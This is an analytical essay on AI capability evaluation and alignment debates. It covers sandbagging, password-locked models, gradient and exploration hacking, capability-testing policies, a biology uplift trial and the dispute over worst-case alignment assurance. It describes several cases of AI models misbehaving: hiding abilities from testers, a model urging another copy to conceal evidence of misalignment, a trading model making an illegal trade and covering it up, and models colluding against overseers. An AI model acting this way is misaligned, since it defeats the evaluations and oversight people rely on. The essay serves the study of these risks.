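Even unlimited effort and perfect tasks would not give an upper bound if the model held back. Sandbagging is the most worrying reason it might do so, but Clymer describes two others. A helpful-only model might still be somewhat reluctant to do harm. A model might also imitate people when it could do better in its own way. For example, if it were asked to fool a detector that reads its internal activity, it might write what a person would write and never work out how to fool the detector.

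Fine-tuning can correct a habit only if the habit appears during fine-tuning. Reluctance to do harm probably affects many tasks, so a few dangerous examples in the training set should expose it. Sandbagging can be much narrower, because a model trying to look safe might hold back only on the few tasks most important to its goals.

Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, one of which tests whether models can secretly collude. The developer randomly picks five tasks for training and keeps the other five for the test. If the model sandbags only on collusion, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set. In that case, the model is never trained on it and scores badly, and the developer wrongly concludes that the model can't collude.

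Putting similar collusion tasks in both sets would help, but fine-tuning on tasks that closely resemble the test may teach the model a skill it did not have. Clymer thinks even GPT-2 could learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appeared in its prompt, so passing such a test after practising it would be very weak evidence of a dangerous capability. Accidentally teaching the skill makes the score too high, and every model will look dangerous if a developer does this often enough.

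A sandbagging model could also use a subtler cue to distinguish training from testing: who wrote the text it is continuing. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to continue solutions that people wrote, whereas in the test it continues its own. Language models can often tell when a passage is unlike anything they would have written, so the model could imitate the human solutions well and then underperform once it recognised its own text. Fabien Roger, whose argument Clymer reports, suggests switching between human and model-written passages at irregular points, so that the model can't predict whose words come next. Reinforcement learning is another option, because the model then trains on its own answers.

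### What happens when researchers hide an ability on purpose

To test whether fine-tuning removes underperformance, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each one to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. They could measure how much of the ability they had recovered by comparing the results with the model's performance when given the password.

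They did this with programming, maths, multiple-choice questions and critiques of faulty code. In the programming experiments, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model. The locked model's usual answers gave little sign of what it could do.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one gives the model less to learn from. Training on one category of maths problem also unlocked the others, and this often worked even when the researchers had locked different subjects with different passwords.

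This fits one of Clymer's arguments for expecting fine-tuning to work, which is that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", so training should need few examples to teach it. But Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training on subjects they had left out when they locked the model, and this was not very effective. That is some reason for concern about the collusion example, in which the developer trains only on tasks where the model isn't holding back. The cases differ slightly, because the lock had spread to the omitted subjects too.

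The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below its own hidden ability, however many it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions of a 2024 test by Anthropic, which elicited dangerous capabilities in Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

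The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, rewarding the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code critiques. It did much worse in maths, because the locked model imitated a weak one that almost never found a right answer, which left little to reward. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems per round. If it succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, about 94% of rounds would contain no success.

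Fine-tuning had created the lock, which might explain why fine-tuning could undo it. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues tested tiny models that they had locked from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, but the amount was still small.

### Harder locks and what the experiments leave out

Other researchers have since used circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations, to make hidden abilities harder to recover. They tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and on programming problems. For the multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the ability even from the circuit-broken models, especially when combined. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, did not work.

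Programming ability was harder to elicit. Only fine-tuning, including training against refusals, recovered the skill from the circuit-broken models. A tester who could only write prompts would have concluded that those models couldn't program well. This is good evidence that testers need access to fine-tuning, and that a bound based on prompts alone deserves much less confidence.

In all these experiments, the researchers created the underperformance themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues note that naturally occurring underperformance might depend on context in more complicated ways than the presence of a password. They also trained their models to do the tasks well before hiding the skill, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. The models' weak answers were imitations of good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point that a real sandbagging model might not provide.

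Clymer adds a limitation that better experiments can't easily fix. Researchers can hide an ability only if they have already seen it, so they can't check whether fine-tuning would reveal one that nobody has managed to bring out. A capable model might also sandbag during a test for sandbagging. He still thinks success with several kinds of lock would be fairly strong evidence, because there is a good theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to work whatever caused the underperformance.

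### Plain failures and deliberate interference

Clymer worries more about ordinary training failures than about gradient hacking. For example, a developer may not be able to afford enough expert demonstrations of dangerous tasks.

Second, people may demonstrate the wrong method. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model trained to copy the humans would check less, and might do worse than it would have without that training. Reinforcement learning avoids this if someone can recognise a good result. If the graders can't tell competent work from excellent work, training won't reward excellent work more, and the model may learn to exploit the graders' mistakes.

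People can partly compensate for a model's greater skill by taking more time, since an expert can spend a week evaluating something an agent did in five minutes. Training may therefore keep working until models are far better than people overall. It could fail sooner for particular skills, such as finding a signal that two copies of a model could use to collude secretly. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of discovering an entirely new type of software flaw. Testers can't train a model to do this with demonstrations, because they have none to show it.

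Rare sandbagging is also hard to train away. Suppose a training set has 1,000 tasks and a model deliberately fails one. Its average score falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, so training has only a weak signal for correcting the failure. If that task is the one that would cause a catastrophe, the developer will miss the dangerous capability.

Some abilities may not come directly from training. A model with long-term memory might learn on the job for a month, even though its training covered only a few days at a time. Clymer points out that developers might not know how to train the model to display that ability, in which case the model could easily hide it.

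In gradient hacking, a more exotic strategy described by Hubinger, a model regularly checks whether it still has its original objective and performs terribly if it does not. Training makes small changes that improve performance. Any small change to the objective would make performance much worse, so training would not change the objective. Clymer isn't sure that this would work. The model would need to understand its own workings very well, and the developer could disrupt the strategy by adding random noise to the model or training only parts of it.

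A simpler trick is exploration hacking, in which the model never tries the strategies that would succeed, so reinforcement learning can't reward them. The model would be doing deliberately what happened by accident in the maths experiments. Hubinger thinks that people could often prevent this by naming a promising strategy and telling the model to try it. Clymer suggests automating the process, with one model proposing strategies and another checking whether the tested model carried them out competently. A person would step in if the results looked suspiciously poor. The method is limited to strategies that people, or a model trained to imitate them, would think of.

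### Signs that a model is holding back

If a developer could show that sandbagging was unlikely, it would not have to prove that fine-tuning removes it. Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence: that the model cannot think of sandbagging as a strategy, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and that it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

The last two make sandbagging difficult. A model that holds back on a few tasks will have low scores that look odd beside the rest, while one that holds back on many is more likely to be corrected by training, because engineers constantly try to make it more useful. But testers can notice an oddly low score only if they know what to expect. Nobody knows how good a model should be at manipulating its own internal activity to fool a detector, so a low score on that test would not surprise anyone.

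When Clymer wrote the post, he thought models could barely reason about deceiving their testers and probably couldn't do so reliably. But METR has since seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. None of this shows that the model sandbagged on a capability test, but it makes it hard for developers to argue that such a model couldn't think of doing so.

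METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed and reported the problems, which suggested that it would notice worse ones. It had also avoided training the model to make its written reasoning look better. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR says it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether the model behaved better or only hid its misbehavior would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't usually get before a release.

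### Whether the tasks cover the harm

A perfectly elicited score can still mislead if the test tasks differ from the real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways in which METR's tasks are easier than real work, all of which METR acknowledges. A computer can score every answer, no other agents interfere, few tasks require careful use of limited resources, and few penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on research tasks inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete there with 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

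These are serious objections to using time horizons to forecast when AI will automate research. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, also examines when the measure is useful at all. The objections matter less for an upper bound, because a test that is easier than the real task overstates how dangerous the model is. Some of them also apply less to attackers, who can often choose a target that suits the model and don't need to produce work that colleagues can maintain.

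The dangerous mistake is to leave a threat out of the tests altogether. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genomic data, that spots a biological threat human experts have missed. Testers would not have a task for that threat, and no amount of fine-tuning on their existing tasks would reveal the omission.

### What the developer can claim

Even when none of these problems arises, the measurement is uncertain. METR (2026) says that the small number of tasks alone often makes its time horizons uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. For recent models, fitting a different reasonable curve to the results would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and could double the 80% horizon. The people whose times set the scale also knew less about each task than an expert doing it as part of their job, so METR thinks it probably overestimates how long the tasks take experts,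 which would make its time horizons too long.

A capability test therefore gives an estimate that depends on stated assumptions. Weak scaffolding, skills the model hides and threats the testers overlook can make the estimate too low, while artificial tasks and training that accidentally teaches the skill can make it too high. A careful developer might say that an attacker with a million dollars and no access to the weights is unlikely to get the model past a certain score with today's methods, provided the model did not hide the skill during fine-tuning. Such a claim can be enough to support a release, but the developer needs to review it whenever someone steals the weights, publishes a better elicitation method or finds that similar models sandbag.

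Safety margins can cover only some of the uncertainty. A developer can allow for a twofold statistical error by halving the score at which it adds safeguards. It has no comparable figure for the chance that a model is hiding a skill or that the testers have overlooked a threat, so it needs separate evidence that neither is the case.

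## What optimists accept in capability testing, and what they dispute

Even a careful estimate of what an attacker could get from a model leaves open what the developer should do about it. Someone who supports capability testing might accept any of these claims:

1. The tests are informative about how dangerous a model is.
2. Developers should run them before release.
3. The strongest version that testers can produce should determine how dangerous the developer considers the model.
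4. A failed test should bind the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back.

Each claim requires more of the developer than the one before. Optimists about misalignment could accept all four, but their published statements support the first much better than the last.

### Narayanan and Kapoor

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents one of the most detailed optimistic positions. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, and consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

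Optimists think some testing is useful. They describe tests for deception as a standard part of evaluating powerful models, and they support early warning systems and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI. They also want more research on how attackers actually use AI, because so little is known about it.

But they doubt that tests can settle whether to release a model. They agree with Marchant and Stevens, who study how to govern new technologies, that assessing risk in advance works poorly for AI because its risks are hard to determine before deployment. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. The shocks they would prepare for include a sudden increase in AI's ability to help bioterrorists and the release of an open-weight model.

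Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose mandatory licences for building models and bans on open weights. They think that governments could not enforce such rules, and that the rules would concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone depend on those companies' security. So they accept the first claim, leave room for the second and reject the fourth when it means a legal ban on release, though they don't object to a developer adding safeguards voluntarily. On the third, they argue that offensive capability alone is a poor measure of risk, because AI also helps defenders.

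### Optimists who are hard to place

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that AI is easy to control. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critical response, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. According to the response, most of their essay is about whether control has an easy technical solution. We can't tell from this whether they would want a developer to hold back a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

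The same is true of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who defends open release and dismisses fears of AI takeover. Neither position implies a view on what should happen after a failed biology test. His arguments and those of Pope and Belrose are compatible with the worst-case bar, but that is not enough to count them as supporters of it.

Some defenders of open release have challenged the evidence for restrictions. *Propaganda or Science*, a post written before 2025, examines a widely praised policy paper that concluded some highly capable models are too dangerous to publish, partly because of the risk of biological weapons. The post disputes the evidence for that risk. Someone who makes this objection might accept a restriction if better tests supported it.

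### Meta's changing rules

Meta has published many open-weight models and still describes openness as a major benefit of its approach. It also has written rules for dangerous capabilities, first set out in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) and then in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version significantly more rigorous.

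| | 2025 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | The model significantly helps with a threat scenario. Meta does not release it. | The model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta releases it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. |
| Critical risk | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario. Meta stops development if it cannot reduce the risk. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one. Meta continues only with adequate safeguards. |
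| Harms that count as new | Those that nobody could cause with existing tools and resources | Those that nobody could cause without general-purpose AI |
| Areas covered | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |

The change at the High risk level is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 rules also required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate, the level at which it could release a model.

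Meta now rates models before applying safeguards and with "maximum elicitation in mind", including the tools and scaffolding available in the planned deployment. Meta thus almost fully accepts the third claim. The rating still depends on the planned deployment, so Meta promises to update its published assessment if it later opens up a closed model.

Meta also accepts the fourth claim, but it enforces the rule itself. The Chief AI Officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk under that officer, decides whether a model can be released. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta justifies one such release on the grounds that several layers of safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels.

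However, Meta is weak evidence about people who dismiss misalignment. Its 2026 rules cover models that behave differently during tests or disable the systems monitoring them, and Meta says it is unrealistic to assume an AI system that has escaped control would always perform as intended.

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar policies and have applied them to models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) combines high hopes for AI in biology and medicine with a commitment to measure and reduce misuse. This shows that people can be enthusiastic about AI's benefits and still accept capability tests. It is weak evidence of what employees who are hopeful about alignment think, because a company's policy need not match their personal views.

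### What attackers can already do

Critics of worst-case scores often object that a high score doesn't account for what attackers can do without the model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models. But they say this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about biological weapons is already widely available online. They consider marginal risk a useful way to compare open and closed models.

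CSIS illustrates the idea with a ladder. Every attacker starts with some rungs in place, AI adds others, and the rest remain missing. The same model could therefore be much more dangerous when used by an attacker who lacks only the rungs it supplies.

This is a good reason to measure what an attacker could do without the model, but testers still need the worst-case score, which estimates what the attacker could do with it. They need both to work out how much the model adds. OpenAI tried to measure both when it compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival open-weight models.

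It is harder to decide whether the starting point should include earlier AI models, because if it does, small increases can add up over a series of releases. Meta's 2025 rules defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who had existing resources, including existing AI models. Its 2026 definition of a new harm avoids part of this problem by leaving out general-purpose AI.

### How much work remains in the laboratory

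A model can explain a procedure perfectly to someone who still can't carry it out. The best evidence on this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks of four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the internet.

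The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the tasks. They had to work out a method and choose the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with AI completed that sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The result surprised many experts because models were already doing very well on written biology tests. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

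AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

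The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

These results support the objection that written tests can exaggerate the danger from novices. But they also weaken the argument that information on the internet already gives novices what they need. In the internet group, 71 of the 76 people failed to complete the core sequence, even though they could use search engines, scientific databases and videos.

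### What the trial can't rule out

So few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A cautious developer should therefore give more weight to the upper end of the pooled estimate, about 2.6 times, than to the lack of a significant difference.

The study also wasn't a worst-case test. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model find a mistake. A skilled attacker could fine-tune a model or build tools around it. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone may not help much. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate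 of "worst-case frontier risk".

The researchers also made the work easier than a real attack by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and not asking anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. Someone who passed every task might still be unable to make a dangerous virus alone.

The models used in the laboratory trial are now old, and the gap between knowledge and practical skill may have changed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because computer tasks don't require manual skill.

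A researcher who helped run the trial says in a post published by METR (2026) that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. But the trial covered only one kind of attacker. Studying whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons will be substantially harder, because researchers would have to recruit the experts and find a safe way to judge whether new designs would work.

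The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives some idea of how laboratory results might translate into harm. Forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the improvement, but a doubling would still be very serious.

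Trials are also too slow to run before every release. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. The METR post proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each model are still reliable. If a trial finds an unexpected danger, the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards, so a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. A developer that plans to publish the weights has much more reason to rely on a pessimistic score before release.

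### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main protection against misuse should come from outside the model. In one of their examples, an attacker finds targets on social media and asks a model to write a persuasive email to each one. The model can't distinguish these emails from marketing, because the malicious plan exists only in the attacker's software. Email filters, browser protections and staff training are better placed to stop the attack. For biological weapons, they would put the controls where people obtain and screen materials.

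Optimists also worry that limiting models would hurt defenders. Google, for example, has used language models to help find security flaws in open-source software. If developers make models useless for this work, attackers may still train their own.

Part of this argument supports worst-case testing. If refusals are as fragile as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, testers should find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Defenders also need to know which new attacks to prepare for, and a capability test before release can give them time to fix weak systems.

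Outside defences can justify releasing a model with a high score, but only if they work against the attack in question. Meta allowed for this in 2025 by considering whether attackers could get computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. It is reasonable to include these barriers in an estimate of harm, but the developer doesn't control them, and they may weaken after the release.

### Pessimists who want more

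People who are more worried about AI often object that capability tests aren't pessimistic enough. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that all leading companies, not just OpenAI, should test versions trained for dangerous tasks.

Some pessimists think passing a test could itself be a warning sign. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, says it is pretty likely that other companies have, or will soon have, models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. A commenter on that piece is more worried about sandbagging, where a powerful model hides its abilities during internal tests, its developer publishes the weights, and copies of the model then spread out of control. The commenter thinks a dangerous model could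 fool current tests quite easily.

*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* also argues that even if there were an easy way to control AI, careless or competitive developers might not use it, and a few people might deliberately build systems that nobody controls. It doesn't apply this argument to capability tests, but the argument fits them well, because one company's testing, however good, does nothing to limit a competitor that doesn't test. This is a reason to make the tests legally binding, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce limits on who builds or publishes powerful models.

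### How far the agreement goes

Agreement is widest on publishing more information. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, and Meta promises to report how it elicited a model's capabilities, how much time and money it spent, and what access outside evaluators had. Critics who think the tests are too weak need the same information to check them.

There is less agreement that a model's risk rating should be based on its strongest version. Major developers accept this in their own policies, at least in principle, but Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to defences and to how people actually use AI. The positions of Pope, Belrose and LeCun are too unclear to count either way.

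The agreement also mostly covers human misuse of models that developers run on their own servers, where developers can accept a failed test without giving up much. For an open-weight model, the same result could mean never publishing it, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject any law that would require developers to withhold it.

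## Why worst-case assurance of alignment is contested

A test that assumes a bioterrorist is using the model is easy to justify because bioterrorists exist. Worst-case assurance of alignment instead requires developers to assume that the model itself may be the adversary. A capable model with aims its developers never intended could look for situations they had not tested and misbehave only there. Its good behaviour the rest of the time would be weak evidence of what it would do in those situations.

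Most optimists would agree that such a model is dangerous, but they doubt that ordinary training is likely to produce one. They also expect developers to notice and correct milder failures first.

### Rare flaws and strong searches

The argument for demanding worst-case assurance of alignment draws on computer security. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, made it in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist.

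The expert imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, only one input in 10^2300 is bad, and a computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program might well find one. A failure rate measured on random inputs is therefore a poor guide to how often the program will fail when someone is looking for failures.

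The philanthropist takes this to mean that the programmer faces a cleverer enemy. The expert replies that the adversary matters less than the optimisation. Any process that systematically selects for an outcome can push a system into states its designers never imagined, whether or not anyone means harm.

*AI safety mindset*, an article on the online alignment reference Arbital, illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. This behaviour would follow from the agent's design, which defines more reward as better, rather than from a malfunction or hostility.

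Worst-case alignment, as formally defined, must hold in every case. Security engineers face the same kind of requirement, because their design has to defeat every attack an opponent could think of. Surviving all the attacks so far doesn't prove that the design will survive the next one.

*Where does adversarial pressure come from*, a LessWrong post, tries to make the argument without assuming that the AI has goals. Every safety measure relies on assumptions, and a very capable learning system is likely to expose the false ones. For example, a developer might delete dangerous material from the training data, assuming the model then can't learn it, but a clever enough model might infer what was missing from the rest of the data. This is a good reason to expect old safeguards to fail as models improve, but it doesn't show that a model would use what it inferred to hurt anyone.

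A commenter on Arbital's article similarly finds it "pretty defensible" to assume that a system built to maximise something may do so extremely well, but "considerably more speculative" to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train networks) may produce a malicious superintelligence. AIXI illustrates only the first assumption, while worst-case assurance depends on something close to the second.

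The reply in that discussion is that this has happened before, because evolution selected people for passing on their genes and they ended up caring about many other things. Quintin Pope, one of the optimists, thinks this comparison is misleading because evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and its rewards, whereas developers adjust the trained network directly. He adds that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to teach them to value, but language models learn about human values from their training text.

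### Assumptions for research and conditions for release

A second lesson from computer security is about design. A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the password file, so he encrypts it and hides the key. A programmer with a security mindset stores only a one-way scrambled version of each password, which is enough to check a login but not to reveal the password. This way, she no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

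Yudkowsky likewise wants AI developers to remove assumptions. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve dangerously fast overnight, he answered that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to check it, so that the developer doesn't have to guess.

This is advice about research and engineering, and a person could follow it without wanting a ban on releasing models that fall short. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, lists several reasons for pessimistic assumptions that people tend to run together. Besides being up against an opponent and choosing from mostly bad options, he gives these:

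- **Generality.** Cryptographers assume that a spy reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier cases. Alignment researchers similarly design some training methods as if they would have no tools for understanding a model's internals.
- **Where effort helps most.** Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as alignment research progresses. A little extra progress then helps about 25 times as much if the chance of disaster is 50% as it does if the chance is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore work on cases that are worse than they expect.
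- **Many small risks.** A terrorist might join the people who label training data and poison it. That is improbable, but Shlegeris thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%.
- **The planning fallacy.** People tend to be too optimistic about their own plans.

Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating two questions: when to expect things to go badly, and when to work on cases where they do. Generality and the value of extra effort are relevant only to the second question. Shlegeris says that many prominent alignment researchers put the chance of doom well below 50% and study unusually bad scenarios for this reason, so their choice of problem isn't evidence that they would require a solution before release.

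Small risks and overconfidence matter for a release, but they make failure more probable without making it certain, and a developer can weigh that probability against the benefits. The presence of an opponent is the only listed reason that justifies insisting that no bad situation remain, so the dispute is about whether the developer has an opponent.

### Whether training works against the developer

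Pope, who put the chance of doom at around 5%, replied to Yudkowsky's arguments in 2023 and saw no reason why intuitions from computer security should carry over to alignment. He argued that most fields do without a security mindset, and that machine learning produces so many odd results that he distrusted intuitions borrowed from any other subject. He compared alignment to raising children, which he described as the one case we know of in which people try to give a general intelligence good values. He thought a parenting book on how to "provably" ensure that children have exactly the goals their parents intend would give terrible advice.

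Pope's main argument is that no one is trying to defeat the training. Attackers adapt to a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks, and soon it blocks almost none. But if an alignment technique produces a model with good values 99% of the time, using it once doesn't make it less effective the next time. Pope considers such a technique very close to a full solution.

A critic replied that the difference between ordinary software and security is whether the system is "thinking back". Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be thinking back and would call for a security mindset. But Pope argued that the laws that govern training are not thinking back, and that today's research isn't adversarial just because someone might create a misaligned AI later.

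The critic accepted this but disagreed about what follows from it. Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, and the critic thought that most combinations of training data and objective would lead to a misaligned program. A developer would therefore need a security mindset to choose the right combination before the search began. Pope thinks the right combination is much easier to find. He cites evidence that, when learning from a few examples, language models trained on more text stop relying on shortcuts and start to generalise as people would. That evidence concerns grammar in a language model from before ChatGPT, so it is only mildly encouraging about the values of an agent that can break into computer networks.

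The critic also answered the point about children, saying that parents do childproof their homes and good teachers choose examples carefully so that pupils can't easily learn the wrong rule. Neither of them stressed a more important difference, which is that a parent's mistake affects one child, whereas a developer runs many copies of the same model. If developers keep training new models, even a 99% success rate leaves about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts goes wrong.

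Pope's objection to covering every situation seems stronger. Torture, hunger or exhaustion could make almost any decent person act badly, but we don't call everyone misaligned. Pope judges people and models by whether they steer towards such situations or away from them. Users look for prompts that make ChatGPT break its rules, but ChatGPT doesn't turn ordinary conversations into opportunities to break them. Pope also notes that GPT-4 gave sensible answers about avoiding manipulation, though a model's statements are much weaker evidence than its conduct.

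*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post on the same dispute, compares a misaligned AI to a badly built bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them and waits for a chance to collapse. One commenter takes a middle position, arguing that nothing works against developers at first, but that they still need very low failure rates because an accidental failure could create an adversary that is hard to correct. The commenter assumes that AI improves gradually and would be much less optimistic if it improved in sudden jumps.

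That position fits Shlegeris's distinction well. It requires strong evidence that training rarely produces a misaligned model. That is a demanding standard, but it doesn't require ruling out every misaligned model anyone can describe.

### What developers can see inside a model

Behavioural tests can't distinguish a good model from one that behaves well only when tested. In *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer that developers can read and alter every parameter of a network, control everything it sees, reset its memory and repeat an experiment exactly, none of which is possible with a human brain. They also expect training to remove a secret plan to kill people, because gradient descent could reuse the plan's circuits to improve the model's performance.

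Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, agrees that developers have this access but questions how much they understand. If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left could probably explain the fault quickly. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also treats access to the parameters as a reason for hope, but is less hopeful because research into what they mean is slow.

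Partial understanding may also help less than it seems to. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares a developer to prison staff who put inmates to work. If the staff start watching one office block, they can reward good work and punish plotting there. This makes the inmates more productive, but the prison is no more secure if they dig their tunnel from the next block instead.

Byrnes's larger objection is about AI that isn't trained like current language models. He finds many of the optimistic claims plausible for systems trained that way, but he expects the most powerful AI to work more like a brain and to keep learning as it runs. Even reading a newspaper would change such a system slightly from the one the developer tested. He also doubts that learning always removes hidden plans, because people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Belrose denied that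 the optimistic argument depends on language models. She thinks it holds whenever developers use their access to a network's internals to align it.

Sam Marks, commenting on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, accepted several of the advantages and asked how intelligent an AI the optimists had in mind. He was very optimistic about models not much smarter than the smartest people, but worried that training more capable ones on human ratings would reward answers that merely look good. Suppose that, throughout training, the person rating a model pressed the thumbs-up button whenever they were happy. The model might learn to value either the person's happiness or the button press, and its ratings would be the same either way.

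Belrose and Pope hope to extend control to more capable systems by having each generation of AI help to control the next. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that this works if each generation is aligned. It may not work if developers have only stopped each generation from doing damage. Models could then cooperate while people could check their work, making each step look like a success, and act against people once the tasks became too hard to check.

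### Whether developers can learn from failures

By late 2025 some researchers thought that experience had largely settled the matter. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

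In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso says he is fairly but not fully convinced of the title's claim. He observes that more training has made models better at following their developers' intentions, whereas the classic theory predicted the opposite. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers and covered it up. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model guessed what they wanted, because clear instructions in favor of such conduct raised its rate to nearly 100%, and clear instructions against it lowered the rate to nearly 0%. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He also points out that nobody had seen a model plan a takeover in its written reasoning.

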